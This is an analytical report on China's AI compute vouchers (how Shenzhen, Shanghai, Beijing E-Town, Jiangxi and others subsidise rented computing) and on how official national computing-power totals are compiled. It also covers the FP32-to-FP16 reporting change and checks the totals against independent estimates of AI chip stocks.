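Shenzhen calls its version a training voucher (训力券), and the city's science and technology bureau sets the rules (深圳市科技创新局, 2025). Suppose a three-year-old robotics company in the city wants to rent 4 million yuan of computing to train a model.

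The company first needs an approved supplier. Shenzhen's Science, Technology and Innovation Bureau (深圳市科技创新局) accepts suppliers that hold a telecom license, can offer at least 300 PFLOPS in FP16, and run a platform that logs how much computing customers use. About 300 fast chips can provide 300 PFLOPS, so a mid-sized local center can qualify. The bureau had approved three batches of suppliers when it issued its 2026 application checklist.

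The company and the supplier then sign a contract that describes the training and states the price. The voucher can pay for a model's initial training, later fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It covers inference only to test the results of training, so it can't pay for running a finished product for customers.

Any company, university or research institute in Shenzhen can apply if it spends at least 500,000 yuan a year on such rentals. Applicants submit the contract, a description of the intended use, audited accounts and tax records. They must also show the qualifications of the project leader and two colleagues, and prove that all three work full time in Shenzhen. The bureau allows itself 60 working days to commission a check of the application, announce the proposed awards and issue the vouchers.

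A voucher covers up to 50 percent of the contract, or 60 percent if the company is less than a year old, and no user can receive more than 10 million yuan a year. The robotics company could therefore get a voucher for 2 million yuan of its 4 million yuan contract. It gives the supplier the voucher and pays the other 2 million yuan in cash.

When the work is finished, the supplier claims its 2 million yuan from the city. Under the bureau's March 2026 redemption guide, the supplier must submit the invoice, proof that the customer paid its own share by bank transfer, records of the service, and interim results of the training. The supplier and the customer must not have investment or ownership ties. Beijing, Shanghai and Jiangxi have similar rules, which make it harder for two related companies to bill each other for computing that never happened. A company that trains on its own chips can't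 get a voucher.

Some other governments reimburse the user instead of the supplier. In Jiangxi, the user uploads the contract, proof of payment and proof of use to the provincial dispatch platform, according to 江西发改's *8月31日截止！江西2026年算力券（数据券）兑现启动* (2026).

### From a few pilots to a national practice

Chengdu started a compute voucher pilot in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies*. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* describes how the NDRC endorsed vouchers after a December 2023 meeting by including them in its guidance for East Data West Computing. Silicon UK's *China Offers Start-Ups AI Computing Vouchers*, citing the Financial Times, reports that at least 17 city governments had promised vouchers by early 2024, so the December 2024 date that Tom's Hardware gives for the first national policy must be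 too late. The typical voucher in early 2024 was worth $140,000 to $280,000, or about 1 to 2 million yuan.

The voucher schemes that spring were modest. 现代快报 (2024) reported that Wuxi set aside 50 million yuan a year and that Yangzhou paid 30 percent of a user's bill up to 2 million yuan. Guizhou, which has a lot of computing power to sell, offered 100 million yuan in cash vouchers.

Later programs offered larger sums. Shenzhen's 2024 guide set a cap of 3 million yuan for a small or medium-sized company and 2 million for a larger one. By February 2025 the cap was 10 million, according to Xinhua's *China's tech hub Shenzhen to launch 10 bln yuan fund* (2025). In December 2024, the city announced a two-year package that included up to 500 million yuan a year for developing and training AI models, according to Shenzhen Daily's *City unveils new incentives to lead in AI industry* (2024). Shanghai's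 economy and informatization commission (上海市经济信息化委) announced 600 million yuan of compute vouchers in July 2025. Wuhan was preparing a 100 million yuan scheme in June 2026, according to 第一财经's *武汉拟发1亿元“算力券” 让算力像水电一样用得起* (2026).

| Place | Money for compute vouchers | Share of the bill | Yearly cap per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 600 million yuan | Up to 30% from the city; up to 100% with district money for early, small firms | – |
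| Shenzhen | Up to 500 million yuan a year | 50%, or 60% for new firms | 10 million yuan |
| Beijing E-Town | 100 million yuan a year | 30% | 20 million yuan |
| Wuhan | 100 million yuan (planned) | – | – |
| Hohhot | 50 million yuan a year | – | – |
| Jiangxi | 30 million yuan in the first round of 2026, shared with data and model services | 20% | 1 million yuan |

Beijing E-Town is a development zone in the southeast of the capital. According to the zone's guide for the first half of 2026, its compute voucher applies only to GPU rental, not to storage, networking or security.

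### Vouchers for models instead of chips

A model voucher pays for the use of a model someone else has already trained. The buyer sends requests to the model over the internet and pays by the token. Shanghai set aside 300 million yuan for model vouchers in 2025, compared with Hohhot's 20 million a year. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, buyers can use the vouchers only for models registered with the Cyberspace Administration of China.

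Beijing E-Town's July 2026 scheme removes most of the paperwork. Companies in the zone buy model services through a single platform run by JD Cloud, the cloud division of the online retailer JD.com. The platform subtracts a subsidy of up to 65 percent each time a company calls a model, according to iEtown's *Beijing E-Town Launches Real-Time Subsidy Platform for Model Vouchers* (2026), so companies don't have to pay in advance and wait for a refund. The zone checks their eligibility against its own database.

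Compute vouchers and model vouchers are merging. Jiangxi pays up to 10 percent of a bill for tokens under the same program as its compute vouchers, and in September 2026 Hubei extended its compute subsidy to models and tokens, the Securities Times reported. This follows the shift in demand from training to inference. It also changes what the government records, because records of model vouchers show only that a customer used a finished model on chips controlled by the company that runs it, while records of compute vouchers concern customers who control rented chips and could train something on them.

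### How much training a voucher can buy

The rental price of a chip varies with its type, the length of the contract and the supplier. Assume 10 yuan for one hour of a card with a peak speed of 1 PFLOPS in FP16. This is an assumed round number, not a quoted price, though it is close to the 11 yuan that each rented card-hour costs a small western center when 70 percent of its capacity is idle. Assume also that the training achieves 40 percent of peak speed. One card-hour then performs

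10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 operations.

A training run of 10^26 operations, about three times the size of the 90-day example in the first section, would need 69 million card-hours and cost about 690 million yuan. The table shows how much of that cost the subsidies alone would cover.

| Subsidy | Card-hours | Operations | Share of a 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical voucher of 2024 (2 million yuan) | 200,000 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 0.3% |
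| The largest voucher in Shenzhen (10 million yuan) | 1 million | 1.4 × 10^24 | 1.4% |
| Hohhot's yearly budget (50 million yuan) | 5 million | 7.2 × 10^24 | 7% |
| Shenzhen's yearly budget (500 million yuan) | 50 million | 7.2 × 10^25 | 72% |

The results depend on the assumed price. At 5 yuan per card-hour, Shenzhen's budget would more than cover the whole run, and at 20 yuan it would cover about a third. Users also pay part of the bill. If each Shenzhen voucher covers half, a full year's budget would support twice as much computing, or about 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

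Shenzhen caps vouchers at 10 million yuan per organization, so its budget is split among at least 50 organizations, which have separate contracts and may use different suppliers. They could combine their computing into one training run only if they had rented chips in the same cluster at the same time. A government that wanted to finance a secret run would find it simpler to order one from a state-owned company with its own cluster.

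The Foreign Policy Research Institute concludes that vouchers are not designed to pay for training large general-purpose models. That is true of the typical voucher, but Beijing has supported much bigger users. The city's 2025 rules required projects in two of three categories, including large-model development, to involve at least 80 million yuan of computing. At the assumed price, 80 million yuan buys about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, more than a third of the total in the 90-day example. The voucher paid only part of such a bill, but the city would have had a record of the whole contract.

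### What the files contain and who can read them

When Shenzhen pays a claim, its officials know who rented the computing, who supplied it, what it cost, what the customer said it was for and what the training has produced so far. Beijing's 2024 rules asked for more detail about the computing itself. The contract had to state how much the supplier would deliver and when, and the price had to be in line with the market. E-Town requires tax invoices, settlement sheets and bank records.

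Some of the information is already digital. The dispatch platform of China Telecom's cloud arm, 天翼云, applies a voucher to one usage bill at a time, and the customer can look up which bills it paid. Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatization (上海市经济信息化委) lets suppliers apply for their customers through the city's dispatch platform. Starting in the next program year, Jiangxi plans to pay most vouchers without an application, and Chengdu announced a similar change in September 2026, according to the Securities Times. Officials need regular data on who used what to pay automatically, so a local government is likely to learn more from the platform as users' paperwork is reduced.

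Outsiders see much less of this. Governments publish the rules, the caps and usually the budget. Shenzhen's procedure includes public notice of proposed suppliers and awards, which should at least reveal names. But the bureau's guides don't specify how much a notice must disclose about each project, and they don't provide for publishing contracts, invoices or usage logs.

Even the amount spent on training vouchers is hard to find. The Shenzhen bureau's 2026 budget groups innovation vouchers with technology projects and international cooperation in a 2.84 billion yuan line for applied research, and gives no separate figure for training vouchers. According to a note in the budget, the bureau leaves out classified projects, as the rules require. The 500 million yuan is a ceiling, and actual spending could be far lower.

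Even an inspector with access to every file would learn little about what the chips had computed. The applicant supplies the stated purpose. A usage log can show how many cards a customer rented and for how long, but training a customer-service chatbot and training a model for military use could produce the same entries. The interim results that Shenzhen asks for are better evidence, because officials can compare them with the amount of computing on the bill. But the officials are looking for fraud, so a customer that really used the computing and can show them one plausible model will satisfy them, even if it trained a second model on the same cards.

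The voucher files also cover only organizations that applied for vouchers, so anyone who wanted to hide a training run could pay full price. Suppliers and customers must be unrelated, so the files exclude Alibaba's training on its own cards and the trillion-parameter model that China Telecom trained on its own compute pool.

### Whether vouchers help small firms or idle centers

Vouchers spread while start-ups were short of chips. Silicon UK reported that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had limited rentals of Nvidia chips in early 2024, keeping most of the chips for themselves and important clients. Vouchers lower the price of computing but don't increase the supply, so they could do little about that shortage.

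The rules often favor organizations that already spend a lot. A start-up with a computing bill of 400,000 yuan gets nothing from Shenzhen, and the minimum for Beijing's 2025 voucher was 20 million yuan even in its least demanding category. One of the first beneficiaries in Wuxi was a subsidiary of the clothing group Hongdou. Its technical director expected to save about 2 million yuan a year.

Newer schemes reach smaller users. Jiangxi pays claims as small as 10,000 yuan, and Wuhan wants to include people who run one-person companies. In September 2026, Beijing added a voucher for small technology firms that covers 25 percent of their computing bills, up to 200,000 yuan a year, or 500,000 for firms in recognized incubators, according to Beijing Youth Daily.

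Local governments also use vouchers to find customers for computing they already have. Yuzhong, a district of Chongqing, calls its subsidy a mechanism for "absorbing" (消纳) computing resources, the word Chinese officials use for finding buyers for surplus wind and solar power. The subsidy applies to computing from public platforms that the district has recognized. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, encourages voucher users to choose local and Chinese-made computing. Tom's Hardware describes filling underused data centers as one of the vouchers' aims.

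The budgets are too small to achieve that nationally. The six in the table add up to about 1.4 billion yuan, which would pay for about 140 million card-hours at 10 yuan each. Customers left 2.4 billion card-hours unused in 2025. Even if vouchers covered only 30 percent of each bill and users paid the rest, the combined spending would buy less than a fifth of those unused hours.

The effect of vouchers could vary greatly between cities. Hohhot's 50 million yuan would pay for about 570 cards for a year, which is less than half a percent of the city's 125 EFLOPS. Wuhan's 100 million yuan would pay for more than 1 EFLOPS for a year, in a city with only about 6 EFLOPS of high-performance computing. Vouchers could therefore keep a local center in business in Wuhan, while in Hohhot they are a minor benefit compared with cheap electricity.

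No published study appears to compare firms with and without vouchers, so it is unclear how much of the subsidized computing would have happened anyway. Jiangxi's program suggests that demand may be limited. Its first round, in August 2026, covered rentals from January to July and was to end when the 30 million yuan ran out. In November the province opened a second round for rentals since August, then extended it to cover the whole year, according to 邵 (2026), *最高150万元！江西第二批算力券开始兑现*. The official reason was to reach more users. Reopening claims for the earlier months suggests that the first round may not have spent all its money, although that could be because many eligible users missed the two-week deadline.

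## How is the official computing-power figure calculated?

China's national total for AI computing is the sum of the speeds that chips could reach, regardless of how much work they do. A card in a half-empty data center in the west adds as much to the total as the same card running around the clock at Alibaba. The companies that run data centers report their capacity, officials add up the reports, and MIIT announces a new total about once a quarter.

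### Four series

The press quotes at least four different series as "China's computing power". MIIT counts machines in computing facilities (data centers, intelligent computing centers and supercomputing centers). CAICT has published its own estimate, based on manufacturers' server shipments, alongside MIIT's. The market research firm IDC publishes a commercial estimate with Inspur, China's largest maker of AI servers. The NDA gives national figures in its yearly report and also has figures for the eight hubs.

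| Series | What it covers | Number format | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIIT | Machines in computing facilities | FP32 up to the end of 2024, FP16 since | 2,592 EFLOPS of AI computing, September 2026 |
| CAICT | Servers shipped in the past six years | FP32, with AI servers converted | 435 EFLOPS in total, 2023 |
| IDC | AI computing, with forecasts | Probably FP16 | 725.3 EFLOPS, 2024 |
| NDA | National and hub capacity | FP32 for 2024, apparently FP16 since | 2,400 EFLOPS of AI computing, June 2026 |

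IDC also supplies some of the shipment data that CAICT uses, so the two estimates are not independent of each other.

MIIT and the NDA published the same totals for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, but their totals for the end of June 2026 differed. Hu Jianbo, who heads the National Institute of Data Development, gave 2.4 million PFLOPS (2,400 EFLOPS), according to the Internet Info Agency (2026), while MIIT gave 2,185 EFLOPS. Hu's growth rate of 50.9 percent since the end of 2025 implies a starting point of 1,590 EFLOPS, the figure both agencies had used. The agencies may have had separate counts all along, or one of them may have changed what it includes. The difference of 215 EFLOPS is about 10 percent of MIIT's total and equals 21 clusters of the size in the 90-day example in the first section.

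### What data centers have to report

MIIT's survey rules become public mainly when local governments pass them on. In January 2024 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2024) asked data-center companies to take part in the ministry's survey for 2023. The survey covered sites with more than 100 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts each. It used separate forms for centers in use, under construction and planned, and for edge data centers, which are small sites close to their users. Companies had eight days to return the forms, both by email and on paper with the company's seal.

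A year later, the Shanghai commission told companies to use an online register instead. The register is part of a national system called the China Computing Power Platform (中国算力平台), and companies had a week to list each site and update its data.

The reporting threshold of 100 racks, or 250 kilowatts, is low. A server with eight fast AI chips draws around 10 kilowatts, so a site with about 200 such chips would reach it. Any cluster that could train a large model is far above that.

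But both notices address the companies that run data centers, which often don't own the chips. A landlord that rents a whole hall to an internet company knows how much electricity the tenant uses, but may not know which chips the tenant has installed. MIIT does not appear to have published instructions for such cases, for broken or switched-off machines, for capacity that two companies both report, or for which number format operators must use. It also publishes no response rate, list of facilities or margin of error, and doesn't say whether anyone visits sites to check the entries.

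The NDA has been more open about its own yearly survey. *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), which sets the survey's rules, mainly concerns data, but some of its forms cover computing. Banks, companies owned by the central government, and the larger software and internet firms report their capacity in TFLOPS (10^12 operations per second) and the share of their servers used for AI. National laboratories report what they own and what they rent on separate lines. Companies in other industries must also take part if they have their own computing center or similar facilities and more than 100 million yuan in yearly revenue, but their form has no line for computing capacity. A private carmaker with a training cluster would therefore report how much it spent on AI and how much data it used for training, but not the cluster's capacity.

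Chinese law requires survey respondents to answer truthfully and completely. The offices that compile the answers compare each figure with the previous year's and query large changes. Defense manufacturers with secret names must respond under their public names, so the survey is evidently not limited to purely civilian firms. The law also forbids officials to release anything that identifies a single respondent, so the public sees only totals.

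It is unclear whether the NDA's national figure comes from this survey. It could also come from MIIT or from the monitoring and dispatch platform, which covered 1,129 facilities at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT.

### CAICT's shipment formula

CAICT estimates capacity without asking data centers anything. It takes the number of AI servers shipped in China in each of the past six years, multiplies it by the average speed of a server in that year, and adds up the results:

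AI computing power = sum over the past six years of (AI servers shipped in the year × average speed of an AI server in that year)

The shipment figures come from IDC, Gartner, TrendForce and other market research firms. CAICT uses the same formula for ordinary servers. It calculates their theoretical maximum speed from the number of processors, the cores in each processor, the clock speed and the operations per clock cycle. For supercomputers, it relies on published rankings.

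Here is an invented country with a small AI industry:

| Year | AI servers shipped | Average speed (PFLOPS) | Capacity (PFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 2 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 2 | 6,000 |
| 6 | 4,000 | 3 | 12,000 |
| Total | 13,000 | | 25,000 |

The country has 25,000 PFLOPS, or 25 EFLOPS. Suppose that in year 7 it buys another 4,000 servers averaging 4 PFLOPS each. These add 16,000 PFLOPS, and the 500 PFLOPS from year 1 drop out. The total rises 62 percent to 40,500 PFLOPS, although the country bought no more servers than the year before.

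The formula counts every server for exactly six years, so it includes servers scrapped after three years and leaves out those still running after seven. These errors matter little because old servers are slow. In the example, the first two years together contribute only 4 percent of the total.

Mistakes about new servers affect the total much more. If 1,000 of the servers from year 6 are in a dealer's warehouse, or in a hall that has no power yet, the formula still counts their 3,000 PFLOPS, which is 12 percent of the total. It also counts idle servers in full and omits any servers that enter the country without the market researchers noticing.

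The method has changed little since the first edition, CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021), which put the country's total at 135 EFLOPS for 2020. That edition left out personal computers, phones, and all of Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. CAICT's later bluebook gives shipments of 330,000 AI servers in 2023 and 1.14 million over six years, but not the average speeds, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

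### The change from FP32 to FP16

China had 280 EFLOPS of computing power at the end of 2024, including 90 EFLOPS of AI computing, according to MIIT figures in China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025). The NDA's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) gives the same total and labels it FP32. People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025) reports an MIIT figure of 748 EFLOPS for AI computing alone in the first quarter of 2025.

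If that change were real growth, the total would have increased eightfold in three months. Over the next three months, it rose by only 5 percent, to 788 EFLOPS.

Almost all of the jump must come from a change in number format. MIIT does not seem to have announced one, but Huanqiu labeled the ministry's later figure of 1,882 EFLOPS, for March 2026, as FP16, and there is no comparable break between the two dates. The table below uses Nvidia's published speeds for common chips, in TFLOPS, to show how much difference the format makes. It leaves out the doubled FP16 speeds that Nvidia also advertises for calculations that can skip zeros (called sparsity).

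| Chip | FP32 | FP16 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 15.7 | 125 | 8 |
| A100 | 19.5 | 312 | 16 |
| H100 | 67 | 989 | 15 |
| H20, made for the Chinese market | 44 | 148 | 3.4 |

The ratio is so large for some chips because they have special circuits for the 16-bit multiplications used in AI, which don't count toward their ordinary FP32 speed. A mix of chips could have an overall ratio anywhere from about 3 to 16.

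MIIT's figures imply that the FP16 total is about 8 times the FP32 total. If capacity grew as slowly in the first quarter of 2025 as in the second, the FP16 total at the end of 2024 was about 710 EFLOPS, or 7.9 times the FP32 figure of 90 EFLOPS. Gu Yekai reported a similar IDC estimate for 2024 of 725.3 EFLOPS, which is 8.1 times MIIT's FP32 figure.

The change of format also explains most of why AI computing exceeded its 2025 target fifteenfold. The implied target was 105 EFLOPS in FP32, and the figure at the end of that year was 1,590 EFLOPS in the new format. At a ratio of 8 between the two formats, that would be about 200 EFLOPS in FP32, roughly double the target.

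People in the industry have mixed the formats too. In 2024 an executive of China Mobile's cloud division said that China had 41 EFLOPS of AI computing in 2023 and that China Mobile had 17 EFLOPS, according to Huanqiu. The company's share was probably closer to 5 percent, not the two-fifths obtained by comparing the figures directly, because the 17 EFLOPS were in FP16 and the 41 almost certainly in FP32.

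The same problem affects the AI share of total computing power. People's Posts and Telecommunications News wrote that the 748 EFLOPS made up 35 percent of the country's total. That would put the total above 2,100 EFLOPS, but MIIT had reported 280 three months earlier. The 35 percent makes sense only as a share of an FP32 total, and it equals the government's target for 2025. If AI chips are counted in FP16 and everything else in FP32, the AI share at the end of 2024 was nearly 80 percent. Forecasts that AI will make up more than 90 percent of China's computing power by 2030 therefore can't be compared with the old target of 35 percent. Xinhua reported one such forecast from the World Computing Conference.

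Some local governments separated the formats before the national change. The Shenzhen Municipal Government's *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划（2024-2025）* set separate targets for 2025 of 14 EFLOPS of ordinary computing in FP32, 25 EFLOPS of AI computing in FP16 and 2 EFLOPS of supercomputing in FP64, a 64-bit format that scientists use for precise simulations. Separate targets are clearer than a single total, because the three numbers measure different things and can't be meaningfully added.

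Another change of number format could inflate the total again. Newer chips can calculate with 8-bit numbers (FP8). An engineer at the chipmaker Moore Threads said this doubles computing efficiency, according to the Henan Provincial Government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025). The AI developer DeepSeek said in August 2025 that the 8-bit format of its V3.1 model was meant for the next generation of Chinese chips. If MIIT switched to FP8, chips that support it would count about twice as much, and the national total could rise by hundreds or thousands of EFLOPS without any new chips.

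### Why there were two totals for 2023

CAICT's bluebook contains two computing-power totals for 2023, both in FP32. MIIT put the total for computing facilities at 230 EFLOPS, while CAICT calculated 435 EFLOPS using its shipment formula. The larger total consists of 140.4 EFLOPS for ordinary servers, 289.4 for AI servers and 5.1 for supercomputers.

The number of servers doesn't support one possible explanation, that many servers were outside the facilities MIIT surveys, for example in company offices, or hadn't been installed yet. The NDA counted more than 25 million servers in use in data centers at the end of 2023, and manufacturers had shipped only about 23 million in six years. However, AI servers made up just 5 percent of those shipments, so several hundred thousand of them could have been missing from the facilities without changing the count much.

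The gap seems to lie in AI computing. A year later, MIIT counted 90 EFLOPS of AI computing at facilities, less than a third of what CAICT had estimated for 2023. The facilities' other 190 EFLOPS exceeded CAICT's combined figure for ordinary servers and supercomputers.

A likely cause is the way CAICT converts AI servers' computing power to FP32. The bluebook's appendix describes measuring it in FP16, but the main text gives a figure "converted" to FP32 without stating the conversion factor. Dividing 289.4 EFLOPS by 1.14 million servers gives an average of 254 TFLOPS per server. Even a server with eight A100 chips has only 156 TFLOPS in ordinary FP32, and most AI servers shipped in those six years were slower, so CAICT probably used a much smaller factor than the 8 that MIIT's figures imply.

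If CAICT halved the FP16 speeds because 16-bit numbers are half as long as 32-bit ones, its original FP16 total for AI servers was about 579 EFLOPS. Dividing that total by 8 instead would give 72 EFLOPS for AI servers and 218 EFLOPS for all equipment, close to MIIT's 230. The two counts may therefore cover nearly the same machines.

This is a conjecture, since CAICT doesn't publish the factor, but it would also explain why the gap grew. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022) gives a facility total of 140 EFLOPS for 2021 and a shipment estimate of 202 EFLOPS, which is 44 percent higher. By 2023 the shipment estimate was 89 percent higher. Over the same two years, the number of AI servers in the six-year sum rose from 500,000 to 1.14 million, so a generous conversion of AI servers would have affected a growing share of the total.

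### The doubling in late 2025

All the figures for AI computing in this table appear to be in FP16 and so are comparable in principle.

| Date | AI computing (EFLOPS) | Change in the quarter | Racks in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 748 | – | 10.43 million |
| June 2025 | 788 | +5% | 10.85 million |
| September 2025 | about 1,054 | +34% | – |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | +51% | 13.73 million |
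| March 2026 | 1,882 | +18% | 14.45 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | +16% | 15.56 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | +19% | – |

The September 2025 figure is calculated from the 146 percent growth that officials reported a year later, so it could be off if MIIT has since revised its older numbers. The June 2025 figures come from a vice minister's speech that Huanqiu covered, and the March 2026 figure comes from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026).

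Capacity doubled in the second half of 2025, rising by 802 EFLOPS. Two-thirds of the increase came in the fourth quarter. Growth then slowed to between 16 and 19 percent a quarter.

New chips must explain part of the doubling. The number of racks rose by 2.88 million in those six months, compared with 420,000 in the previous quarter. If all 802 EFLOPS had gone into the new racks, each would have averaged about 280 TFLOPS, less than the FP16 speed of one A100. The new racks therefore had more than enough space and power for the chips. The increase equals about 800,000 chips of 1 PFLOPS each, and whether China could obtain that many depends on chip supply.

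The survey may also have covered more sites. By August 2025, only ten provincial-level regions had connected their platforms to the China Computing Power Platform: Shanxi, Liaoning, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Shandong, Henan, Qinghai, Ningxia and Xinjiang. Beijing, Guangdong, Inner Mongolia, Guizhou and Gansu, which have some of the country's largest computing centers, had not. If MIIT relied on the platform for its quarterly totals, the figures would have risen as regions connected to it.

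The timing of the yearly survey could have had a similar effect. In Shanghai, companies had to complete their entries for 2024 by 13 January 2025. Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026) reports that the vice minister Zhang Yunming announced the figure for 2025 on 21 January 2026, so a similar schedule would have given MIIT a fresh survey in time. Any sites that were missed in the quarterly updates but counted in the full survey would all appear in the December total. Wider coverage would also raise the number of racks, so that number alone can't show how much of the increase was new construction.

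Wider coverage can't explain the whole increase, because the total had already risen by a third in the third quarter and has kept growing by around 300 to 400 EFLOPS a quarter since. If companies were installing about 300 EFLOPS a quarter in late 2025, new chips would account for about 600 of the 802 EFLOPS. The other 200 would have come from wider coverage or from companies hurrying to finish projects before the end of the five-year plan. The installation rate is an assumption, and if companies installed chips more slowly in 2025 than in 2026, wider coverage would account for more of the increase.

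A third possibility is that MIIT changed its counting rules. It is unlikely to have changed the number format again, because the March 2026 figure is labeled FP16. But it could have begun to count capacity it previously left out, such as clusters that internet companies keep for their own use, without changing the label.

In February 2025, IDC (2025) forecast 1,037.3 EFLOPS of AI computing power for that year and 2,781.9 for 2028. MIIT's total for the end of 2025 was 53 percent above the forecast, and by September 2026 it had nearly reached IDC's forecast for 2028. IDC may have underestimated growth, as it did the year before, when it forecast 33.9 percent a year, which it raised to 46.2 percent in the new forecast. MIIT may also count things that IDC doesn't. MIIT hasn't released a breakdown of its total by province or type of owner for June and December 2025, which would show why the figures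 differ.

### Why the east has 91 percent in one count and less in others

CAICT uses shipment data that show who bought each server, so it places 91 percent of the country's computing equipment in the east. The top five provinces and cities, led by Beijing, bought 92 percent of AI servers and 81 percent of ordinary ones in 2023.

Facility counts assign each server to the place where it runs. Jiangsu, one of the richest eastern provinces, had 284 data centers with 88.29 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, including 65.51 EFLOPS of AI computing, according to the Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). The city of Hohhot had almost twice as much AI computing as all of Jiangsu, if the 125 EFLOPS that Lian reported is measured in the same number format.

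Both methods are valid. Knowing which regions are investing is useful for economic planning. But inspectors looking for training runs would need to know where the chips are, and they would search the wrong places if they relied on CAICT's provincial rankings.

The NDA's figures for the hubs are also confusing. In the first quarter of 2025, the eight hubs had 215.5 EFLOPS. AI computing made up 80.8 percent of this, or about 174 EFLOPS, which was 23 percent of MIIT's national total for AI. According to Hu Jianbo, the hubs had nearly 90 percent of the national total by June 2026, or more than 2,100 EFLOPS.

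Construction can't explain a twelvefold increase in 15 months. The three largest western centers with published totals, in Qingyang, Guizhou and Hohhot, have less than 600 EFLOPS in total. Like the hubs' rack count, the older figure probably left out many data centers in the hub regions that the newer one includes. A hub share of 90 percent is therefore compatible with Guo Jin's estimate that the east still had 55.9 percent of AI capacity in June 2026, and it doesn't mean China has moved its computing west.

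### Reasons to report too much or too little

Local officials have capacity targets to meet, which gives them a reason to report high numbers. Beijing, for example, aimed for 45 EFLOPS of AI computing by 2025, according to Huanqiu. A city meets such a target by installing the chips, whether or not anyone uses them.

An operator can also raise its figure without reporting chips that don't exist. It can use Nvidia's advertised speeds with sparsity, which are twice the normal ones, or include machines elsewhere that it only has the right to rent out, as the Siming center in Xiamen seems to do. The NDA queries large changes from one year to the next, which would catch an operator that suddenly doubled its figure but not one that had used the higher speeds from the start.

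Official definitions also make a weak center look better. An official glossary on the Beijing city government's website defines a data center's "utilization rate" as its rack occupancy.

The available comparisons show no sign that MIIT grossly exaggerated its total up to early 2025. Its facility total was lower than the shipment estimate in 2021 and 2023, and its 748 EFLOPS for March 2025 was only 3 percent above IDC's estimate for 2024. We have less evidence for the period since then, when the official total has more than tripled.

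Private companies may prefer to underreport their computing power. A large AI developer gains nothing from letting competitors guess how many chips it has, and a company that bought Nvidia chips despite American export controls has a reason to leave them out of a government register. The law requires honest answers, but MIIT hasn't published how often it finds false or missing entries.

In a national total, overstated capacity in one place can offset capacity left out in another. If local governments' overstatements added 10 percent to the September 2026 figure, real chips with about 260 EFLOPS of capacity could be missing from the register and the total would still look right. That is the combined peak speed of 26 clusters like the one in the 90-day example.

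## Do the official totals match independent counts of AI chips?

China's official total can be checked against estimates of how many AI chips are in the country, which outside analysts have made mostly from chipmakers' sales. The most detailed estimate is about 1.8 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025, and MIIT's total for that date converts to about 1.6 million. The figures are close, but the chip estimate is so uncertain that an official total a million higher would also have been consistent with it.

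### From EFLOPS to chips

An H100-equivalent is a chip's peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022 and serves analysts as a common unit. The H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 0.989 PFLOPS, according to Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, an article for the research group Epoch AI. The conversion is therefore a single division:

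H100-equivalents = official total in PFLOPS ÷ 0.989

| Date | Official total (EFLOPS) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 million |

Xie Cun, who heads MIIT's telecom bureau, announced the September figure at a press conference, as reported by 周 and 赵 (2026), in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*.

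The right-hand column counts H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Huawei's Ascend 910B counts as 0.38 of an H100 and Nvidia's newer B300 as about 2.5, so a million H100-equivalents could be 400,000 B300s or 2.6 million 910Bs.

The division also assumes that the official total is in FP16. Huanqiu described MIIT's March 2026 figure that way, and *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*, an unsigned repost, does the same for an NDA figure for July. Neither is an official explanation of how the total is calculated. If operators reported the speeds Nvidia lists with sparsity, which are doubled, the same total would represent fewer chips. In the extreme case, the December 2025 total would represent about 0.8 million chips.

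### ChinaTalk's count of the supply

In April 2026, Aqib Zakaria tried to add up every AI chip available to Chinese users in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Subtotal inside China | 1.82 million | – |
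| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable because Nvidia and its American rival AMD are publicly traded and report their sales. Since October 2022 the United States has barred them from selling their best chips to China, so they designed slower ones for Chinese customers. Nvidia's H20 is the largest item by number of chips, at 1.5 million. Each H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's speed, so together they count as 224,000 H100-equivalents.

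Zakaria used the median estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. CNAS (2025) extrapolated this figure from known cases with a probabilistic model. Zakaria counted each chip as one H100, although CNAS assumed that about a third were slower A100s.

For 2025, Zakaria ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing a random value for each unknown from a plausible range 200,000 times to see the spread of results. The median result was 312,000, up from 240,000 because American prosecutors had accused executives of the server maker Supermicro of plotting to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

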